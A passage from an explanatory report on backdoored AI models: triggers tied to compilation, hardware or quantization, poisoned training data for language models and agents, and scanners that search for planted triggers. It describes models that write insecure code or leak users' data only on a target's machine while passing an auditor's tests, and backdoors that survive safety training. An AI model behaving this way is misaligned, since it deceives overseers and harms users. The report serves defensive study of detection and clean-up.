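Compiled models gave the planted answer to inputs containing a cue about 90% of the time on average, with rates between 70% and 100% for individual combinations of model and task. Uncompiled models answered inputs with the cue correctly about 93% of the time. Compiled or not, the models answered every input without the cue correctly.

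The cue was a set of numbers added to the model's internal representation of the text, so a user could not type it. A second version of the attack needed no cue, but it affected only inputs the researchers had picked beforehand.

Success rates were lower when the researchers switched to a different compilation mode without preparing the model again, but the paper's figures conflict on how much lower. The text gives an average of 74%, the corresponding table averages about 61%, and a separate comparison for one of the models gives 34%. Whichever figure is right, a planter who prepared the model for the wrong mode would lose much of the effect. With only two possible answers, 61% is not far above what a model would get by guessing.

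Compilation can also change a model's answers by accident. The blogger dyb reports in *on trusting semantic level trust* that a study of compilers searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found "natural" triggers in 31 of them. These are patterns that nobody planted but that could change the compiled model's answer. A deployer who finds that the compiled and uncompiled versions disagree therefore has a reason to investigate, but not yet evidence of tampering.

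### Why two graphics processors can give different sums

Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits of any number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, which it stores as 100. It adds the second 0.4 and stores 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it stores as 101:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \rightarrow 100 \qquad\qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \rightarrow 101$$

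Neither calculation is faulty. Each type of graphics processor divides a long sum differently among many small units that work at the same time, so different types add the numbers in different orders.

Real processors keep more digits, but even a tiny discrepancy can change a model's answer, because a model usually outputs the answer with the highest score. If "safe" scores 0.5000001 and "unsafe" scores 0.5000000, a change in the last digit can reverse the result. Someone planting hidden behaviour can arrange such a near-tie.

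The discrepancies are also repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that two common programs for running language models give exactly the same output under the same conditions, and a different output under other conditions. This makes hardware stable enough to serve as a trigger. It also helps testers who lack the original type of processor, because the paper reproduced results exactly by imitating that processor's calculations in software on other Nvidia hardware.

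### Backdoors in image classifiers

Möller and colleagues tested three image classifiers on five Nvidia devices: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and a virtual partition of an A100. For each pair of devices, they made 100 attempts, each aimed at making an altered model label one randomly drawn image differently on the two devices.

Reported success rates were above 94% for every pair whose arithmetic differed. The ResNet-18 classifier ran identically on the full A100 and the virtual one, so there was no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy, so a general accuracy test would not have revealed the changes.

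It was harder to make one device give the wrong label while the other four stayed correct. Success ranged from 64% to 99%, and all the results below 90% came from one model, a vision transformer. The success rate stayed above half with up to four target images in the same model, but the attack became ineffective with five.

Möller and colleagues also traced where the two devices' calculations diverged. In the vision transformer, most of the divergence arose in the first layer, while in the other two models it built up gradually across many layers. A defender who monitors only one layer therefore can't expect to catch every case.

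The main weakness of this attack is that the attacker must have the exact image in advance. They could get one known picture past a filter, but they could not make a hospital misread its patients' scans, because they would not have the scans.

### Language models on different machines

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, removed that restriction. They altered a language model so that its behaviour depended on the platform (the hardware and the software that runs the model on it), whatever the prompt. In a first test, the model added an invisible character to its answers to mark which platform it was running on. The character was correct in 92% to 99% of answers, across groups of two or three platforms that included Nvidia processors, a Google chip and servers at Amazon and Alibaba. The lowest figure was for two closely related Nvidia processors.

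In the second, more worrying test, researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model programming tasks that tend to produce insecure code and checked the code it wrote with an automated scanner.

| Model and platform | Answers with a security flaw |
|---|---|
| Comparison model without the harmful training | 11.8% |
| Altered model on the auditor's H200 | 15.7% |
| Altered model on the target's A100 | 49.0% |

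An auditor with an H200 would see a rise of about four points, with an uncertainty of more than three points, and would probably attribute it to chance. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

The planter in this study needs access to the type of machine the target uses and has to know which model the target will download. Loose and colleagues point out that types of hardware cluster by region and organisation, so the platform can roughly filter who gets which answers. But a backdoor tied to the A100 would affect everyone who runs the model on an A100, and one tied to a common quantization method or compiler mode would be similarly broad. Such triggers are therefore good at separating a testing laboratory from the users but poor at targeting a single customer.

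In November 2026 the security vendor CertiK published *Weight2Shell*, which describes a test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the same open-weight Qwen model first on a Mac and then on a remote A100. Given the same greeting each time, the agent opened the Calculator program on the Mac and replied politely on the A100. The weight files had matching digital fingerprints, and the model's code contained no check for the device's name.

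CertiK traced the effect to very small numbers. Doubling $2^{-130}$ should give $2^{-129}$, which the model's number format can represent exactly. In 4,096 tests, about half with negative numbers, the A100 always gave the correct result, while the Mac always returned zero. A part of the model whose output depends on such a value can therefore be active on one machine and inactive on the other. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the technique could also make the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

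CertiK sells security services and benefits from interest in new threats, and its demonstration opened a calculator but gave no success rate. *FloatDoor* is better evidence of how reliably such a backdoor can work. CertiK's demonstration adds evidence that the difference can affect the commands an agent runs. Codex had permission to run programs in both cases, so a harmful command could have run just as easily.

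### Defences against hardware triggers

Möller and colleagues tried four defences on their image backdoors.

| Defence | Share of backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Processing several images together | Near 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the case |
| Lower numerical precision while running | About 25%, 20% and 10% in the three models |
| Random noise added to the image | Most, until the noise became fairly large |
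| One step of fine-tuning on clean images | 6.0%, 0.3% and 0% |

Busy servers already apply the first defence in normal operation, but it left some backdoors fully working. Lower precision helped more but was unreliable. After three steps of fine-tuning, fewer than 1% of the backdoors survived in each model.

A change in precision that the planter did not prepare for, whether higher or lower, seems to disrupt these backdoors. When Loose and colleagues ran their altered *FloatDoor* model at higher precision than usual, the share of prompts for which both platforms produced the right marker fell from 100% to below 1%. The model had been prepared for the usual lower precision. The image backdoors worked very well at that same high precision because Möller and colleagues had prepared them for it.

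Removing the smallest 10% of the weights also broke the *FloatDoor* marker with almost no loss of ability, whereas higher precision made the model considerably slower. Loose and colleagues ran these tests only on the harmless marker, not on the insecure code. They caution that a planter who expected a defence might be able to get around it, and they left that question for later work.

For compilation, *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* proposes much the same measures: adding noise to the inputs, changing how many inputs are processed at a time, changing the precision, and lightly fine-tuning the model. It concludes that fine-tuning is effective but gives no success rates for any of the four.

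### Fine-tuning as a clean-up and as a trigger

Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the practical remedy for hardware-triggered backdoors, and their results support them. Anyone who turned this into a general rule for downloaded models would run into the ETH study, where fine-tuning is what sets off the behaviour. The experiments so far point in every direction:

| Backdoor | Success before fine-tuning | Success after |
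|---|---|---|
| Hardware trigger in image models (Möller and colleagues) | Above 94% | 0% to 6% |
| Older kind of image trigger, new datasets (Li and colleagues) | 91% to 100% | 4% to 64% |
| Keyword in a coding agent's files (Syros and colleagues) | 84% to 95% | 84% to 96% |
| Advertising in small language models (Gloaguen and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.1% to 65% |
| Dormant image trigger (Li and colleagues) | Below 1% | Above 99% |

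Differences in mechanism explain much of this. A hardware backdoor depends on a near-tie between two answers, which almost any change to the weights breaks. A coding agent that has learned to act on a keyword doesn't depend on anything so fragile, and ordinary coding examples don't train it to ignore the keyword. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar variety among agents alone. Later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left others intact and "rerouted" the rest, which presumably means that the harmful behaviour came back in another form.

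One training step was enough to remove most hardware backdoors, while the ETH behaviours took a few hundred steps to emerge. A very short clean-up might therefore remove a hardware backdoor without activating an ETH behaviour, but none of these studies tested both on one model. In any case, a deployer who is fine-tuning for a real purpose will run far more than one step.

Lowering a model's precision can also either disable hidden behaviour or trigger it. It disabled most of the image backdoors, but quantization, a more drastic reduction, triggers a whole family of attacks on language models. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore suggest that users quantize a copy of the model or add noise to its weights before fine-tuning, which takes little compute and could reveal behaviour that fine-tuning would otherwise activate later.

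Fine-tuning on clean data helps against one kind of backdoor but can activate another, and a deployer who has only a suspect file cannot tell which kind it might contain. It is safer to treat the clean-up as another change to the model that invalidates earlier test results. The order of the steps matters for the same reason. If the hospital fine-tunes its model, tests it, and then sends it to the contractor for quantization, the tests cover backdoors triggered by fine-tuning but miss those triggered by quantization.

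## Experiments on poisoned datasets

If a contributor alters examples in a dataset to plant a backdoor, the backdoor forms only when someone else trains a model on them, and the contributor needs no access to that model. The fictional hospital fine-tunes its assistant on a public collection of medical questions and answers. Even if it starts with a clean base model and trains on its own server, altered examples in that collection could create a backdoor in the assistant.

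The collection's other users may see nothing wrong. People who only search it will probably never open the altered examples. People who train a model on it also get the backdoor, but they may never encounter the trigger. Someone who trains on a small random sample may not get a backdoor, because the sample may contain too few altered examples to have a measurable effect.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a trigger that one target would meet in its normal work, a request mentioning a file path that contains a particular company's name. The researchers planted a command by altering 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train the models as agents. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the planted command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the requests that contained the name. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of their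 answers.

Counting any success in 32 tries makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If each try succeeds with probability $r$, and $r$ is the same for every request, then

$$1-(1-r)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.08$$

The average success rate for a single try could be as low as 8%, though it would be higher if some requests worked much better than others. Even 8% would be enough for an attacker whose target makes such requests all day.

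### How many altered examples it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

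With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

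The researchers chose gibberish output, a very simple behaviour, partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

Two studies of agents looked for similar thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on one 4-billion-parameter model and counts the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send users' information to an outside server.

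| Planted behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a phrase (Souly and colleagues) | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Hidden tool calls (*SilentCall*) | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually about 1,000 examples |
| Leaking data through a tool (Boisvert and colleagues) | 40 examples | 100 examples, for 97% success |
| Leaking data while browsing (Boisvert and colleagues) | Fewer than 225 examples | 454 examples, for 99% success |

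In *SilentCall*, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but *SilentCall* varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

The often-quoted figure of 250 documents to poison a language model applies only to the behaviours tested. In one version of the pretraining experiment on agents, which used a rare string as the trigger, reducing the poisoned documents to 2,500 cut the success rate from 20% to 1.4%, even when counting any success in 32 tries. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The experiment had only one run at each level, so the exact figures are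 uncertain, but making an agent run a particular command seems considerably harder than producing gibberish.

### When the share matters instead

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They trained models on data that carried a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poisoned, and doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference.

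The likely explanation is that clean data contradicts some planted behaviours and not others. Suppose that $n$ poisoned examples and $c$ clean examples meet the condition under which the behaviour should appear. The poisoned share of what the model learns about that condition is

$$s = \frac{n}{n+c}$$

A rare trigger phrase never occurs in the clean data, so $c$ is zero and $s$ is 1 however much clean data there is. A general preference applies to many kinds of ordinary questions, and every clean answer to such a question is evidence against the preference. Adding clean data therefore raises $c$ and lowers $s$.

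This account is rough, because a single poisoned example on its own would also make $s$ equal to 1 but would not give the model enough repetition to learn the connection. Still, it suggests which conditions a large dataset will dilute. A public medical collection contains many correct answers about children's doses and probably none that mention the hospital by name, so adding more clean data does least to weaken a condition aimed at one deployment.

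Clean examples can even help hide a backdoor, by teaching the model what to do when the trigger is absent. Of the 36 *SilentCall* models that learned the backdoor from data with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make models prefer one company over its competitor generally, without a trigger. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the chosen company 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the rate was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the preference.

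*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoning only 0.001% of the pre-training text was enough to create a backdoor that survived later training and made the model produce gibberish when triggered. It also reports that preferences introduced by poisoning persisted in the fine-tuned models, so broad changes do not always fade.

### Three ways to poison an agent

Boisvert and colleagues compared three points at which an attacker could intervene. The first is the fine-tuning dataset. The second is the base model, which the attacker releases with a backdoor and the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. The third is a web page or tool that a stronger "teacher" agent uses while recording demonstrations for a smaller agent to learn from. In this third case, the attacker never has access to the dataset, and the developer who compiles it may be honest.

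| Where the attacker intervenes | Success, tool-use benchmark | Success, web benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning dataset | 97% with 100 examples | 99% with 454 examples |
| Base model, measured after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Page or tool the teacher visits | 100% | 92% |

For the third route, the trigger was the same malicious instruction that had misled the teacher. Smaller agents that had not learned from the poisoned demonstrations already followed it 17% of the time on the tool-use benchmark and 41% on the web benchmark, so the training made an existing weakness much worse.

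Poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, and many more than agents with no extra training. On the tool-use benchmark, learning from the compromised teacher raised task success from 22.6% to 43.8%. A developer who saw a dataset nearly double the agent's performance would have little reason to throw it away.

Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor from the base model, even when the developer used a clean version of the data that had planted it. The test was harsh, though, because 50% of the examples for the tool-use model and 25% of those for the web model had been poisoned, far more than the attack needed. A second test applied reinforcement learning on clean tasks to a model trained with 5% poisoned data. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing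 the task, so an agent that leaked a customer's details could still earn it by completing the customer's order.

### Detectors and their false alarms

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether four commercial and open safety models would flag the malicious examples in the directly poisoned datasets.

| Safety model | Web data: caught | Web data: false alarms | Tool data: caught | Tool data: false alarms |
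|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

On the tool data, all four flagged clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones. In a dataset of 4,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would flag about 2,070 clean examples and 8 poisoned ones, because it reacts to addresses and card numbers, which ordinary shop conversations contain. Patient questions would presumably cause the same problem.

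Detection was much better in one test, where the poison came from web pages the teacher had visited and AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. More than 370 of the 1,242 would have remained, and Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough, since 225 had produced some effect in the earlier test. However, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, so the filter might have made the backdoor considerably less reliable.

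The experiments also tested a detector that looks for unusual activity linked to the changes fine-tuning makes in a model's weights. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on the tool-use benchmark and 100% on the web benchmark. The detector had learned what was normal from data that differed from the agent's real tasks, so it classified nearly all of those tasks as unusual.

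### Datasets that change after publication

Some datasets are published as a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the data. Publishers have distributed large image collections this way to avoid storage costs and copyright problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the pages can change after the publisher has checked them. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later users download from it.

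In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections, each with hundreds of millions of images. Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains to measure traffic, without serving any images, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have altered. They found no evidence that anyone had used this method against the two collections they checked.

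Here, who receives the poisoned images depends on the download date. Two organisations can use the same list and train on different images, so an early user's report of no problems may be accurate but not apply to later downloads. Wikipedia's periodic snapshots had a related weakness. Volunteers usually undo false edits within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot would stay in every copy of that snapshot.

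Six of the ten datasets in the original study have since adopted integrity checks, which let users confirm that a download matches what the publisher indexed. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without these checks. The checks also don't help if the content was already poisoned when the publisher indexed it.

### Behaviour that survives cleaning

Cleaning a dataset usually means removing examples that look suspicious. The poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* consists of ordinary-looking short answers to ordinary questions, filtered to remove every detectable reference to the person, country or religion it promotes. Models trained on this data still learn to favour that target, even if they come from a different developer than the model that wrote the answers. Draganov and colleagues measured this by asking 50 versions of a question about the model's favourite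 leader, country or religion and counting how often the answer named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

The experiments tested 11 ways of cleaning the data. Some were unrealistically strong, such as using a language model that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked.

| Trained model and target | After random removal of 10% | After filtering by the informed model | After rewording every answer |
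|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |

The informed model flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, although it caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. The paper calls the reductions in the attack's success marginal, which is fair for most of the filters, but rewording the answers cut the success rate by more than half in the last two rows. Another filter, trained on examples of the poison, reduced the Stalin preference to zero but failed against the other three.

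The main experiments used only poisoned training data, so they better represent a publisher who supplies a whole dataset than someone who adds a few hundred examples to a public collection. The datasets also suit only settings where developers want short answers, and naming a favourite country is very different from giving a wrong dose.

Draganov and colleagues also built a conditional version of the attack, using a dataset in which half the data was poisoned. The models named Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, and filtering and rewording did not prevent this. The condition was imprecise, because mentioning the United States also had some effect. When they swapped the two subjects, the attack was much less effective.

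Questioning the finished model was more useful than cleaning the data, at least for the unconditional version. With direct questions, an automated judge flagged a problem in all tests of a poisoned model and in 30% of tests of a clean one. The same questions were substantially less effective on the conditional version because they did not contain the trigger.

### Misleading averages and later training

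The average success rate of poisoning attacks may be close to the actual rate for only a few individual targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2026) ran 900 attacks on an image classifier, each meant to make it mislabel one chosen picture. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks worked every time and 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time. The pictures that the clean model classified most confidently were generally harder to attack.

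Xu and colleagues left out backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger, so these numbers do not apply to the language models above. The warning about averages still matters, because someone attacking a single hospital cannot make up for a failure there with successes elsewhere.

A more basic objection is that attackers lose control of their data once it enters someone else's training process. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argued that developers clean their data carefully and then train in several stages, and that later stages may overwrite what the model learned earlier. They also thought most research simply assumed the attacker could get data into the training set.

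The evidence is mixed on whether later training stages weaken a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the pretraining study of agents, preference training with data from the same public collection only reduced the success rate from 92.0% to 91.3%.

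The planted behaviours probably explain the difference. The preference data trains models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor, but it contains little that would discourage an agent from running a command when it sees a certain file location. Even training that directly opposes a backdoor does not always remove it, since the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training.

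Sanderson and colleagues also doubt that the clean training removed their backdoor. When they poisoned the preference data as well, the attack succeeded with amounts of poison that had much less effect in either stage alone. In one type of training, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both restored the behaviour. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore approve two that are harmful together.

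### What filtering can establish

Reading a random sample of a dataset has the same limits as testing a model on random prompts. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 300 has about a 47% chance of seeing none of them. A reviewer who does see one still has to recognise it. An automated filter can read every example, but it also has to recognise the poisoned ones.

Filters can lower the number of poisoned examples even when they cannot recognise them. Graf and colleagues simulated adding text to the public comments on stored web pages and followed it through a standard process for preparing training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the added comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages where the text remained. Multiplying these gives

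$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about one page in 750. At that rate, someone who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They did not test it on live websites, whose defences against spam might stop many of the attempts.

The filters removed pages based on their language and general quality, not on whether they contained poison, so pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. An attacker who wrote better text or chose better pages might get more poison through.

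A filter can show that a dataset contains few examples of the kinds it reliably recognises, but not that the remaining examples are harmless or too few to matter. The number that matters depends on the hidden behaviour, which nobody knows in advance. Rewriting the text with another model has similar limits. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. A wrong dose in a medical answer would be a false claim in normal language, so a model rewording the answer would probably keep it.

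## Searching a single model for a hidden condition

A hospital that downloads a base model or an adapter usually gets no training data to filter, and it may have no earlier version that it trusts. It can still search the model itself for a trigger. The theorems on undetectable backdoors suggest that no search will work on every model, so a deployer has to know which backdoors a search tends to find and how often it flags a clean model.

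### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only a model's files and does no training.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it write what follows, 510 times, with different settings for choosing the next word. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples most strongly. Depending on the type of model, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger.

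Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, joins fragments that overlap, and passes on the results from the largest group.

It then cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates an average score:

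$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

A low score is suspicious. The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

- $A(x)$ is the attention that flows from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, meaning how much the candidate influences the way the model processes the other words. In backdoored models this was low for real triggers, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
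- $H(x)$ is the entropy of the model's next words, or how unpredictable they are. Four equally likely continuations give an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain one gives 0. A trigger with a fixed reply brings the entropy close to 0.
- $D(x)$ is lower when the candidate makes the model's usual answer less likely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries each on 24 simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it runs an automated code checker instead and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

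A candidate can pass this last test without being the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their smallest model a single token from a five-token trigger, the backdoor still worked about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. There was no clear pattern by model size.

### What the scanner found and missed

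Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
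| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models and 5 of the 6 insecure-code models. In three of the five fixed-reply models it missed, the search found part of the planted reply instead of the trigger. The scanner reported no backdoor in those three, but a person reading its list of candidates would have had good reason to look closer.

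The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close because a leaked phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, since $1-0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$. Even a rate of 1% would produce tens of thousands of false alarms if someone scanned all of Hugging Face. The paper also reports clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test, not for the insecure-code test.

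A false alarm costs a single hospital less, and a clean scan does tell it something. Suppose its engineers think there is a 1% chance that a model contains a fixed-reply backdoor like those in the tests. The scanner missed 12% of these, so after a clean scan the chance is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.12}{0.01 \times 0.12 + 0.99} \approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12%. The scan leaves the chance of a backdoor that the scanner cannot find almost unchanged.

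The test models also had many chances to memorise the poisoned examples, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-reply task contained the same trigger and reply. Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 250 documents in a far larger body of text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested no model with such a small share of poisoned data. If such a model leaked its poisoned examples less often, the scanner's remaining steps would have little leaked text to analyse.

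Microsoft's claim that the scanner requires no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is fair for the leaking step. But the researchers set the weights in the score separately for the two tasks and chose a final test to suit each one. A backdoor that made the hospital's assistant give a wrong dose to certain patients would not make all the assistant's answers alike or add flaws to code. To detect it, someone would have to suspect wrong doses and write a test for them.

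Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that someone planting a trigger could train the model to respond only to that exact trigger, and that they did not study triggers that depend on context.

### Searching for a feared behaviour

A defender who suspects a particular behaviour can start from that behaviour instead of from leaked text. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, replying in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one famous person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference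 model and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor.

The simplest search, which did best, adds one candidate trigger at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appears. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Hughes and colleagues also tried three searches that use gradients, which indicate how to change an input to make a chosen output more likely. These never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them.

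The 14 successes are less impressive than they look, because the researchers put the planted trigger in the list of candidates, along with about 24,000 random tokens. They also tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment tested whether the ranking could pick out a trigger already on the list, not whether a defender would have thought to try it. In a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only 18% of the time. A well-funded defender could try all 130,000, but there are about 17 billion possible pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

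According to the paper's summary, this search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some of the failures do seem to come from ineffective backdoors. In the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, the strongest negative-tone backdoor worked only 5% of the time. In other cases, misbehaviour without the trigger made the trigger hard to identify. One 4-billion-parameter model labelled harmful messages as safe for 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger's first-place ranking there was uninformative. In another setting, the trigger ranked 345th. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, concluded that no technique reliably found the backdoors.

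#### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by looking at the weights. Let $B$ be the strength of the signal for refusing a request in the model's internal activity. They calculate

$$\sigma_1 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

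The mixed derivative measures how much a small change to the input $x$ alters the influence of the weights $\theta$ on that signal. A low ratio $\rho$ suggests that the candidate bypasses the refusal mechanism. Most planted triggers had low ratios and most jailbreaks did not, so discarding high-ratio candidates removed most of the false ones.

This could be a useful second step, but the paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results. The researchers may have changed it after seeing the data, so the method needs testing on models that were not used to choose the cutoff.

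#### When the trigger is a person

The backdoor against a famous person has no special word for a search to find. When the conversation concerned that person, the strongest version at each model size wrote negatively about them in 55% to 100% of answers, compared with at most 3% otherwise. Putting the person's name in front of an unrelated question might not make the model discuss them. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a defender who doesn't already suspect the right person would miss it.

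A hospital has an advantage over a general auditor here because it can list the names that matter to it, such as its own and those of its departments and suppliers, and ask the model about each one.

Triggers based on meaning may also respond to inputs outside their target. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general. If a backdoor aimed at one hospital generalised in the same way, it would also act at other hospitals, any of which might notice it.

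#### Indirect signs of tampering

Planting a backdoor changed the models' TruthfulQA scores much more than their other benchmark scores. TruthfulQA scores fell in models that had learned to answer harmful requests and rose in models with the negative-tone and famous-person backdoors.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could use these shifts as a warning. This would be difficult because they measured each shift against a model that had received the same training without the poisoned examples. A deployer with a single suspect model would not have that second model to compare against.

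Weak safeguards are easier to measure. Some of the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models answered 23% to 45% of harmful requests without any trigger. These rates are reason enough not to deploy those models, but they are poor evidence of a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning had a similar effect in the ETH experiments.

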